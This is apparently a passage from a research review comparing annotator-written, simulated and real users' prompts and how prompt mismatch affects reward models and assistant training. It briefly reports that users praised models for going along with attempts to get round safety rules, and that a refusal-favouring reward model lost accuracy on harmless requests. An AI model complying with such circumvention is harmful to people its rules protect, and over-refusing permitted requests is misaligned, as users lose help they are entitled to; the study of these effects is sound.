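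### Change over a user's history

Users also change how they ask as they gain experience, which is different from drift within a conversation. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno studied this in *Show or Tell?* (2026), using only the first message of each WildChat conversation. After removing spam and simple factual questions, they had 211,414 messages from 18,964 users. They split each message into the request itself, any background or pasted text, any role given to the model, and the remaining phrasing.

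Their main analysis covers 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. For those with at least twenty, the researchers compared the first conversation with the twentieth. First conversations often opened with a bare request, but by the twentieth more users included context with the request. Individual users also varied their phrasing less over time. The tenant might begin with "write an email to my landlord" and, weeks later, paste in her previous letters without being asked.

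This may widen the gap between experienced users and annotators, who have no such letters to paste. Zhu and colleagues didn't study annotators, and they left out every message after the first, so their results can't show whether conversations wander.

### Do annotators drift more than users?

No published study appears to have used the same embeddings to measure topic drift in both annotator-written dialogues and real-use logs. The closest comparison is of how people phrase successive messages. In *Amulet*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label the dialogue acts in each message, such as asking a question, confirming something or saying thanks. They compared HH's help conversations with WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from real-use logs, using only conversations with at least four user messages.

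The type of act changed from one user message to the next in 79–80% of cases in HH and 56% in WildFeedback. A broader label, which separates talk about the task from comments on the previous reply and from social courtesies, changed in 34% of cases in HH and 14% in WildFeedback. GPT-4o's labels were noisy: when the researchers ran it twice, the type of act differed for 25–29% of messages. The noise was about the same in both datasets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

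The act can change while the subject stays the same, however. In one of the researchers' examples, a person who has found a baby bird asks what to do, confirms that they can use a phone, says "Okay, thanks" and asks what comes next. The act changes from one message to the next, but all four messages are about the bird. The person mentioned the phone only because the model had asked about it, so some of HH's higher rate may come from how its models replied.

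Suh and Chang provide less direct evidence. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It recognised 86% of the conversations from HH, the highest share for any dataset, and 26% of those from WildChat-4.8M. But HH includes attacks that Anthropic collected, which are probably easy to spot, and the classifier may have recognised HH conversations from their opening prompts. On three logs of real use, a classifier given only the opening prompt was 68.8% accurate, and adding the later messages raised this only to 72.5%. The researchers didn't repeat this test with HH.

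The idea that annotators drift more than users is therefore only a hypothesis. In its favour, an annotator who has to continue after a satisfactory answer may well move to a related subject, such as from the largest dinosaur to the largest whale. OpenAssistant's guidelines even listed a complete change of direction as a suitable reply. On the other hand, asking for more detail takes less thought than finding a new subject, and Anthropic told its attackers to stick to one subject. In *ThoughtTrace*, whose participants were also paid, about 76% of follow-ups extended the earlier task and 17% were completely new requests. But those participants brought their own tasks and could open a new chat for a different subject.

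PRISM's length rule offers a way to test the hypothesis that having to continue makes people wander off topic. Every participant had to write a second message, but writing a third was closer to a free choice, although the request to vary the length put some pressure on that too. If the hypothesis is right, second messages should be less related to the opening prompts in PRISM than in WildChat, and the gap should be smaller for PRISM participants who went on to write several more messages. Researchers would need to match the datasets for topic and message length. They would also need to separate gradual drift from abrupt switches, since WildChat's users may change the subject more often because they have another task to do.

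## Recruited people, simulated users and actual users compared

Researchers can separate the effect of being recruited from the effects of different websites and models by having paid and unpaid people talk to the same system. Amazon did this with a spoken chatbot about five years ago, and a university team earlier with a phone line that gave bus times.

### Paid and unpaid people on one system

In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) wanted a program that could judge a chatbot's replies from users' reactions. They used 687 conversations with real users, which averaged 11.7 turns, and 87 with paid users, which averaged 14.5, about a quarter more.

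*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022), written by the same team a year later, describes the two groups more fully. The real users were members of the public who started a conversation through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and ended it whenever they liked. The paid users were in-house workers whose main job was to help collect data. They were told to test and probe the chatbot rigorously, and the researchers considered them much more proactive than real users. The groups thus differed in experience and purpose as well as pay, and any of these differences could explain the longer conversations.

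The difference in length is also less certain than it appears. The 2022 paper divides the 687 real conversations into three sets for training and testing. One set of 132 averaged 14.3 turns, almost the same as the paid conversations, and the other 555 averaged about 11. All 687 came from people who had chosen to leave a rating. The paper reports about 100,000 conversations and 5 million turns for the whole collection, or 50 turns per conversation. Either people who left ratings had unusually short conversations, or the totals count something else. If real conversations averaged 50 turns, the paid ones were much shorter than normal.

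The ratings don't show which group was happier with the chatbot, because only the real users rated their own conversations. An outside annotator rated conversations from both groups and marked each reply as appropriate or not, but neither paper reports the average for each group. Users and onlookers do judge conversations differently. In the real users' conversations, the share of appropriate replies had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotator's overall rating and only 0.16 with the user's own. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest this is because the annotator could reread the transcript, while users may have forgotten the earlier part of a spoken conversation. The annotator also couldn't hear anyone's tone of voice.

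These results come from an earlier generation of chatbots. Amazon's system combined hand-written reply templates with a model based on GPT-2, and people mostly chatted with it about films, music and the news. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a modern assistant that helps with emails or code.

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007) is older still but more informative about users' needs. Ai, Raux and colleagues used Let's Go, an automated line that answered calls to Pittsburgh's bus company outside staff hours. They took 200 calls from the public over four days. They also paid 39 students to call the same version of the system from a laboratory, with three assigned journeys each, and analysed 102 of those calls.

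The students used more words per turn and took more turns, while the public interrupted more, asked for help more often and pressed more telephone keys. Ai and colleagues suggest that the students were more patient and tried harder. Surroundings also affected the dialogues, as the system picked up only background noise in 20% of the public's first turns, compared with 2% of the students'.

Students and members of the public also began their calls differently. Each student had a map showing a starting point and a destination, and often began by naming one of them. Most members of the public began with a route number, and many already knew which bus they wanted and only needed to know when it came. The researchers had given the students a sensible reason to call a bus information line, but not the most common one.

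The students completed 80.7% of their tasks and the public 67%. However, Ai and colleagues counted a call as complete once the system had enough information to search its database and had reported a result, so a call in which a student let the system search for the wrong destination would still have counted as complete.

In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) draw on their experience with Let's Go and define a real user as someone with a personal need for what the system offers. They argue that a real user won't accept a wrong answer, while a paid user will give up the original goal to avoid a longer conversation. In their example, a paid user asks a restaurant system for Eritrean food. The system asks whether any kind of food will do, and the user says yes. They say a real user would object and explain what Eritrean food is like, but this response appears to be their own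 illustration of what they expect, not a record of what a user did.

The students in Ai and colleagues' study didn't hurry, perhaps because they were paid to take part and had come to a laboratory anyway. Incentives may also lengthen conversations. In two pilot studies described in *ChatBench* (2025), recruited participants answered test questions with a chatbot's help, and the conversations were slightly longer in the pilot that added incentives.

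Paid crowdworkers also wrote longer messages than unpaid players in a fantasy role-playing game. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) reports an average message length of 18.3 for crowdworkers and 11.9 for players. But the crowdworkers were talking to one another and the players to a model, which may well have led the players to write less.

### Simulated users and people in the logs

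Recent research has focused on a different substitute for users, the simulated user. This is a language model that writes the user's messages, usually so that a developer can test an assistant without recruiting anyone. Like an annotator, it has to express a need it doesn't have. Researchers have compared simulated users with people far more carefully than they have compared annotators with actual users.

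In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with actual ones. They selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task. A model summarised each task in a phrase, such as creating a résumé for an accounts assistant position. Seven simulated users then pursued the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

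Six of the seven simulated users came from three ordinary models instructed to act as a user. Each model played two roles, an unspecified human and a person invented to suit the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes. The seventh was UserLM, a model its developers trained on WildChat to write users' messages. The error rates in the table come from a rule-based grammar checker.

| Writer of the user's messages | Turns per conversation | Words per conversation | Error rate |
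|---|---|---|---|
| Actual users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, unspecified human | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, invented person | 6.3 | 524 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, unspecified human | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, invented person | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, unspecified human | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3, invented person | 5.2 | 412 | 2.0 |

Actual users wrote about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 300 when playing an invented person. The turn counts are less informative, because the researchers made every simulated user continue to the fourth turn and stopped it after the tenth. They also limited UserLM's messages to 3–25 words, as its developers recommend, so it could not have written long ones.

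The simulated users generally revealed more about themselves than actual users did, including made-up relationships and plans, and most praised the assistant far more. The researchers sorted users' feedback into types and compared the shares with the same mismatch measure they used for the logs and ChatGPT. To match actual users, between 25% and 45% of the labels would have to change for the six prompted simulators, and 7% for UserLM. UserLM had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the log it was trained on.

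The simulated users' requests are closer to the problem annotators face. For job applications, people in the logs mostly asked the assistant to write or edit something. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, tended to ask how to improve a résumé, which is a natural question for someone who doesn't have one. UserLM sounded more like a person, but in these conversations it rarely mentioned the clients and colleagues that real applicants bring up.

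Not all simulated users are agreeable, though. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed. Several models read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Another model then judged whether the real and simulated users pushed back in that message, meaning that they disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on their position.

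| Writer of the next message | Pushback after the assistant disagreed | Pushback after it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The first two rows cover 1,777 conversations and the Claude rows about 195 each. Four of the five simulated users pushed back more often than people did. This doesn't contradict the praise that Liu and colleagues found, because Huang used newer models and chose moments when a user had an opinion to defend. The figures leave out people who closed the chat instead of replying, and the judging model was conservative, so actual users may have disagreed more often than the table shows.

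GPT-6 Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. When a model judged the assistant's position correct, Luna pushed back in 21% of cases after the assistant disagreed with the user and 16% after it agreed. When the model judged the position incorrect, these rates rose to 49% and 58%, while actual users' rates both rose by only about five points. In one conversation, a user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole because the hole evaporates first, and the assistant agreed. The actual user then restated the argument. Luna, writing as that user, explained why the argument was wrong, using knowledge the user lacked and without the user's attachment to the claim.

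### Simulated users and recruited people

Other comparisons use recruited people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, which tests how an assistant handles customer-service requests. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each followed written instructions to complete four shopping tasks, such as modifying an order. Simulated users worked from the same kind of instructions.

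The simulated users included politeness markers, such as "please" and "thank you", in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for the participants. They also asked questions more often, in 18.8% of turns compared with 9.8%. Both groups wrote a similar number of words per turn. Shopping tasks mostly call for an order number and a choice, so they give users less reason to write long messages than planning a trip would.

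Seshadri and colleagues also examined who was responsible for failed conversations, using 45 with participants and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the failures with participants and 40% of those with simulated users. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people naturally bring. But some of these mistakes may occur only when people work from instructions. A customer returning her own lamp may describe it badly, but she can't forget to return it because she missed a line on a task sheet, as a participant can.

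Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with the same test in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people from Prolific play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. They then scored 31 simulated users by how closely their behaviour, ratings and success rates matched the participants'. The best simulated user scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users tended to give all their information at once. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without comment, whereas participants were more likely to complain.

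*PRISM-X* comes closest to comparing simulated users with annotators. The researchers paid 530 of PRISM's original participants to return in 2025. They wrote opening prompts on request, picked the best of four replies, and kept talking to all four models for at least two minutes. They received PRISM's three instructions and a fourth asking them to talk about their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using that person's demographic details and self-described values.

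A model scored the messages from 1 to 10 on several qualities. For praising the assistant and agreeing with it without good reason, participants averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. Nine in ten of the participants' scores were 1, the lowest possible. The simulated users also scored higher for volunteering personal information (3.93 against 2.54) and much lower for sounding natural (2.27 against 7.28).

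Given the same instructions, the participants and the users simulated by GPT-4o chose different subjects. The simulated users favoured general policy questions such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the participants raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict or immigration to the UK, and some discussed events more recent than GPT-4o's training data. Messages also varied far more in meaning between participants than between simulated users, most of all when the subject was the user's emotional wellbeing.

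The simulated users were also poor judges. After talking to the models, they gave the same overall ranking as the participants, but they picked the individual participant's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They also chose the model listed first 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time, while the participants' choices were spread fairly evenly across positions.

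### Which people count as the human standard

All five studies compare simulated users with humans, and several call those humans real users, but the people had very different reasons for writing.

| Study | Human side | Source of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Their own |
| Huang | People in WildChat | Their own |
| Zhou and colleagues | 451 participants from Prolific | A task written for them |
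| Seshadri and colleagues | Participants, mostly from Prolific | A task written for them |
| *PRISM-X* | 530 returning PRISM participants | Their own idea, on an assigned theme |

Comparing simulated users with different groups of people can change which one looks best. UserLM was the closest overall to the people in the logs, but it scored 62 out of 100 in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, near the bottom. Its training on WildChat may have taught it to write like someone bringing a loosely defined request to a chatbot, which doesn't help much when it plays a customer who must supply the right booking details. The two studies also measured different things, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to the choice of people.

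A study with recruited participants leaves part of the distance to actual users unmeasured:

simulated − actual = (simulated − recruited) + (recruited − actual)

In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated users were polite in 39.2% of turns and recruited people in 19.9%, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. Nobody has measured the difference between recruited people and actual customers for these tasks. If actual customers were polite in 10% of turns, the difference between them and simulated users would be 29.2 points. If they were polite in 30%, it would be only 9.2. The comparison between recruited people and actual customers is also the one that matters for annotators, because annotators write on request, while customers write because they need something.

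### Which findings might apply to annotators

These experiments don't include annotators writing dialogues for assistant training, so applying their results to annotators is an inference. The inference is most plausible when a simulated user behaves oddly because it has no need of its own, and least plausible when it does so because it is a language model.

Like simulated users, recruited annotators probably write from invented needs. GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve a résumé, the students in Pittsburgh asked for directions instead of departure times, and PRISM's participants hardly ever brought a document to edit. Each started from a description of a task or theme, without the circumstances that would have led to a more specific request. Annotators' conversations should be less alike than simulated ones, because annotators have children, jobs and opinions about the news, and the participants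 in *PRISM-X* drew on theirs.

Cooperativeness covers both what people say and what they tolerate, and the two should be considered separately. Annotators are unlikely to praise an assistant much, given how little praise the participants in *PRISM-X* gave. They may be more willing than users to accept a mediocre answer, because nothing depends on it, as Eskenazi and colleagues argue. They also have less reason to misbehave when their task is to ask for help. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied 227,637 conversations between unpaid members of the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages.

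Annotators may do something similar to Luna, which tended to correct the user it was playing. An annotator who types Anthropic's question about machine screws and pasta knows that its premise is false and will be pleased when the model says so. A user who sincerely holds a false belief may be annoyed by the same reply and argue with it. The annotator's preference comparisons would then favour correcting people, but would contain few examples of how to keep someone who disagrees listening. Nobody has tested this, and an annotator can also choose to defend a false claim convincingly.

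Wordiness is a poor way to distinguish recruited people and simulated users from actual users. A model can produce 300 words as easily as 20, but an annotator has to type them, and the user messages in HH were short. Recruited people did use more words than unpaid ones on the bus line and in the fantasy game, so length seems to depend on the task and the pay. Some simulated users, such as UserLM and those in the shopping tasks, are not wordy either.

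Simulated users' flawless grammar is also unlikely to carry over to recruited people, except where guidelines forbid typos, because people make typing errors whether or not they are paid. In one of its two roles, even GPT-5.2 had about as many detected errors as actual users.

These comparisons assume that annotators write their own messages. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey on two recruitment sites, in which checks flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on MTurk and 8% of 50 on Prolific as using a language model. A survey isn't a conversation with an assistant, and HH dates from before ChatGPT. But if an annotator today has a chatbot write her side of a dialogue, the dialogue becomes a simulated one and could take on the wordiness, politeness and clean grammar of simulated users.

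## Training on annotators' prompts and on users' prompts

Differences between what annotators and users ask for harm users only if they affect how the trained assistant behaves. This is most likely to happen through reinforcement learning, which trains the assistant to get high scores from a reward model. The reward model may score responses inaccurately when similar requests were rare in its training data.

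### How a mismatch lowers accuracy

A reward model's average accuracy depends on how common each type of request is and how well the model judges it:

average accuracy = sum over request types of (share × accuracy)

Suppose a reward model picks the reply people would prefer for 75% of short questions and 55% of long tasks. These numbers and the shares below are invented for illustration.

| Prompts | Short questions | Long tasks | Average accuracy |
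|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 55% = 74% |
| Users' | 60% | 40% | 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 55% = 67% |

The 7-point drop is the 35-point change in the share of long tasks multiplied by the 20-point gap in accuracy. Comparisons of annotators' prompts with real-use logs measure only the shares, so they can't show how much accuracy a developer loses.

An accuracy of 55% is barely better than chance. If the reward model learned from short questions that people like a friendly, tidy reply, training could make the assistant's long documents friendlier and tidier without making them more accurate. The damage also depends on which prompts the developer uses for reinforcement learning. With annotators' prompts, the assistant gets little practice on long tasks. Using users' prompts with the old reward model may be worse, because the assistant then gets plenty of practice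 on long tasks with poor guidance.

Reward models can lose a lot of accuracy outside the subjects they were trained on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports tests of reward models built from six small language models and trained on general chat. On average, they picked the better reply in 75.2% of chat comparisons but only 62.1% of comparisons about maths and code. Rewording or translating the replies in the chat test reduced accuracy to 66.5%. Reward models trained on maths scored 97.1% on maths but 50.5%, about chance, on chat and code.

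But accuracy doesn't always fall. The researchers also tested implicit reward models, which score a reply by how much training has raised a language model's probability of writing it. Those trained on chat were more accurate on maths and code (72.0%) than on chat (64.6%). Chat also differs from maths much more than an annotator's email request differs from a tenant's. These results make it plausible that training on annotators' prompts reduces accuracy on users' prompts, but they don't show by how much.

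### Models trained on the logs

Both teams that published large logs also trained models on them. They tested these models on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 2 on WildChat conversations and called it WildLlama. It scored 6.35, compared with 6.26 for Llama-2 Chat, which Meta had built from the same base model with the help of annotators. WildLlama did better on the first part of each question (6.80 against 6.41) and worse on the second (5.90 against 6.12). In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, Llama-2 Chat's answers won more often. This may be because only Llama-2 Chat had gone through reinforcement learning.

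Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on two subsets of LMSYS-Chat-1M and tested both versions on MT-bench. The first version, trained on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, scored 6.03. The second, trained on 39,000 conversations with open models that were selected by visitors' votes, scored 5.86. They attribute the lower score to the open models' weaker answers. Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations, scored 6.17 after training on about 11 times as much text as the first version. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about as good as ShareGPT's, but warn that the dataset may contain some of MT-bench's questions.

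None of these results from 2023 and 2024 isolates the effect of the prompts, because the models also learned from different replies. The source of the replies can matter far more than the differences above. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) trained a newer Llama model on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It scored 4.15 on MT-bench when trained on the best reply available in the log for each prompt, and 6.82 when trained on new replies from a much larger Llama model. This improvement is about thirty times WildLlama's lead over Llama-2 Chat.

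A second experiment with LMSYS prompts supports the same conclusion. Researchers had two versions of one model, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after, answer the same 250,333 prompts. Models trained on the later version's answers scored notably higher (*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, 2026).

Researchers can't correct for the effect of the replies just by accounting for how capable their author was. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), several models answered the same questions, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each one's answers. The strongest of these teachers, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7 on the CL-bench test, while a middling teacher produced the best, which scored 22.8.

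MT-bench is also an odd way to test whether training on users' prompts helps users. People wrote its questions by hand to test models, so they are closer to annotators' prompts than to the tenant's email.

### Changing the prompts but not the replies

Ma and colleagues also ran a cleaner test. They compared users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with Magpie, a family of datasets whose prompts came from language models. Magpie's creators had given a model only the text that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue, so that it made up a request. In two of the comparisons, the same model answered both sets of prompts and the number of training examples was equal:

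| Model that wrote the replies | Examples | Users' prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Users' prompts did better both times, but they may have had some advantages. To match the size of the Magpie datasets, Ma and colleagues kept the highest-rated examples from a pool of about 450,000, roughly the best ninth for the smaller set. MT-bench's questions were also designed to cover common types of request on the LMSYS website.

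The comparison suggests that prompts written by people have something that prompts invented by language models lack. It didn't include annotators' prompts, so it can't show whether this depends on the writer wanting an answer. No one seems to have published an experiment that uses one model to answer both annotators' and users' prompts, then trains otherwise identical models on each set.

An experiment to test whether the mismatch between annotators' and users' prompts matters would be cheap by current standards. Researchers could take equal numbers of opening prompts from OpenAssistant and WildChat and have one model answer them all. They would then train one copy of a base model on each set and test both copies on unused prompts from each source. If each copy did better on prompts from its own source, the mismatch would matter. If one copy did better on both, its prompts would simply be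 better training material.

Testing on a single source can be misleading. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained three copies of one model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Chatbot Arena and the rest from other datasets. It then compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of a standard Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the scores hardly changed and were slightly lower with Arena data (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

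Arena data therefore helped most with Arena prompts. Some of the gain may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of those visitors sent in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The Arena examples may also have had better replies than the others. Even if the prompts did cause the gain, a developer whose users don't resemble the Arena's couldn't count on the same improvement.

### Training on one group of users and testing on another

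Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied mismatches within WildChat. They divided its English conversations by date, by region (including California, Paris and Tokyo) and by kind of user, based on when people first appeared in the log and how many messages they sent per day.

For each test, the researchers trained one model on prompts from the group it would be tested on and another on prompts from a different group or an earlier period. Both started from the same base model and learned to imitate the replies in the log. GPT-4o then compared their answers to 100 new prompts. The researchers repeated this for 192 combinations of training and test data and three base models. They also scored the similarity of the two sets of prompts from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

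| Groups differed by | Similarity of prompts | Matched model won | Mismatched model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average. This figure measures how often they lost, not how much worse their answers were.

A larger mismatch didn't always go with more losses. Prompts from different kinds of user were slightly more similar than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by kind of user lost about twice as often as models mismatched by date. The design of the tests probably explains part of this. In the tests by date, the matched model learned from all the months up to the test, including those the other model had learned from. In the tests by kind of user, the two models learned from separate groups.

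The results by user type and region are surprisingly one-sided for models with the same starting point. Better replies in some groups can't fully explain this, because models trained on those groups should then also have won on other groups' prompts. Repeated templates may have contributed, since Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent variations of the same prompt. The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate, but the matched model may still have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

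If annotators are considered one more group whose prompts differ from those of an assistant's users, the study suggests that training only on annotators' prompts would be risky. But the study included no annotators' prompts, used no reward models, and trained each model on a much narrower range of data than a commercial assistant gets. Training on logs of users' prompts may carry a similar risk. If training on prompts from one group of WildChat's users prepares a model poorly for another group, training on all of WildChat may prepare it poorly for a bank's customers.

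### Annotators judging replies to users' prompts

A developer can use prompts from real conversations and still pay people to judge the replies. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the replies, two per prompt, for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. At least three annotators rated each reply.

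The team took its prompts from users but changed their distribution. It removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code, because its annotators weren't qualified to judge the replies. It then sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each. Under even sampling, a topic that makes up 5% of users' requests shrinks to about 0.1% of the dataset, while one that makes up 0.01% grows to the same size. The team also sampled evenly across five levels of complexity, except that it gave the highest level double weight. If it had enough prompts at every level, a third of the dataset would be at the highest.

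Quotas like these can improve a reward model's accuracy on rare requests, perhaps while reducing it on common ones. They also make the model's average accuracy on the dataset a poor guide to its accuracy in use. A developer can correct for this by measuring accuracy on each type of request and weighting each result by that type's share of actual use, as in the formula above.

About 29% of the prompts were conversations with several turns. For licensing reasons, the team couldn't safely use ChatGPT's replies, so it had one of its own models write new ones between the users' original messages. The follow-ups in such a dataset come from real users but respond to replies that have been replaced. For example, the tenant's second message might ask the assistant to take out an apology that the new draft doesn't contain.

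Judging a stranger's request is also harder than judging one's own. The annotators' agreement about helpfulness was initially 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after the team improved the process, for example by clarifying how to rate replies to unclear requests.

Wang and colleagues compared datasets by training a copy of the same Llama model on each and testing the copies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse reply.

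| Training data | Overall | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% |
| HH | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% |

HelpSteer2's advantage came partly from difficult chat, where both replies can look good. On ordinary chat, the model trained on HH did best. Users' prompts may have helped with the difficult cases, but HelpSteer2 also had newer replies and more careful ratings. Its team and their supplier discarded about half of all ratings, including many from annotators who often disagreed with the others. These results support the collection method as a whole but don't show how much users' prompts contributed.

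### Learning from users' follow-ups

Users often reveal what they think of a reply in their next message, so a developer could try to learn from those messages without paying anyone to judge the replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which a user seemed dissatisfied. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new reply to the user's earlier message, either from that message alone or with the user's complaint as a guide. The researchers then trained two small models on the new replies.

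They used MT-bench and WildBench, whose questions come from the same source as WildChat and are longer and more complex. Higher scores are better on both:

| Log and model | MT-bench: message alone | MT-bench: with complaint | WildBench: message alone | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
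| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised three of the four scores on MT-bench, whose questions researchers wrote, and lowered every score on WildBench, whose questions came from actual users. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that many WildBench requests are already precise, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow precise instructions less closely. For example, if the tenant complains that an email is too long, the new reply will be short. A model that learns to give that reply to her first message, which didn't mention length, may start writing short emails for people who wanted long ones.

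Praise is also unreliable because, the researchers found, users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round safety rules, and some users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would therefore reinforce some replies that should have been refusals.

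Careful filtering can make follow-ups more useful. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify a sample of 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, and it labeled 82% as expressing no clear opinion of the reply, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. From the whole log, the team extracted 186,000 examples with a usable signal and trained reward models on them without preference comparisons.

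The larger of the two reward models scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. But it scored 69.7%, higher than all eight, on a test of whether reward models can resist being swayed by length and style. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports success with WildChat's follow-ups. Its two methods improved personalisation and instruction-following over the baselines. One method rewrites unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, and the other scores replies using a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

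A few wrong labels can still strongly affect whether a reward model favours refusing or answering. Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases, fewer than one in 300 examples. With the corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a justified refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. However, its accuracy on harmless requests, where answering is right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

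Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size that came from different numbers of users. Reward models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate. This may be the best evidence that having so few authors hurts a dataset like HH, much of which came from about 20 people. But the larger groups of users probably also wrote about more subjects, so a few annotators who covered many subjects might do better than the result implies.

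### The case for annotator-written prompts

Annotators know that they are producing training data. WildChat's visitors agreed to have their conversations collected, but Zhao and colleagues warn that some visitors may have included personal information by accident. The release also contains hashed IP addresses and browser details, which could allow someone to link conversations by the same person. The people whom users write about, such as a landlord, haven't agreed to anything and might object to appearing in a training set. This problem doesn't arise when an annotator invents the landlord.

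Protecting privacy can also create a mismatch between training prompts and users' prompts. HelpSteer2's annotators had to skip any prompt containing personal details such as a name, address or phone number. Letters, CVs and email threads usually contain at least one of these, so the rule probably removed many of the pasted documents that make users' prompts different from annotators'. An annotator can instead write a complete letter with invented names, if the company pays her for the time.

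Some important requests are too rare to collect from logs in large numbers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for self-harm, although it probably missed others. At that rate, a developer who wanted 10,000 examples would need a log almost twelve times as large, and would be training on messages from people who may have been in danger. Annotators can write such messages on request, and a company can hire annotators with relevant experience.

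The average accuracy formula understates the value of these examples, because it gives a bad answer about dinosaurs the same weight as a bad answer to someone in crisis. A developer could instead weight each type of request by its share multiplied by the harm a mistake would cause. Rare requests where mistakes are dangerous would then justify many more training examples than their frequency suggests.

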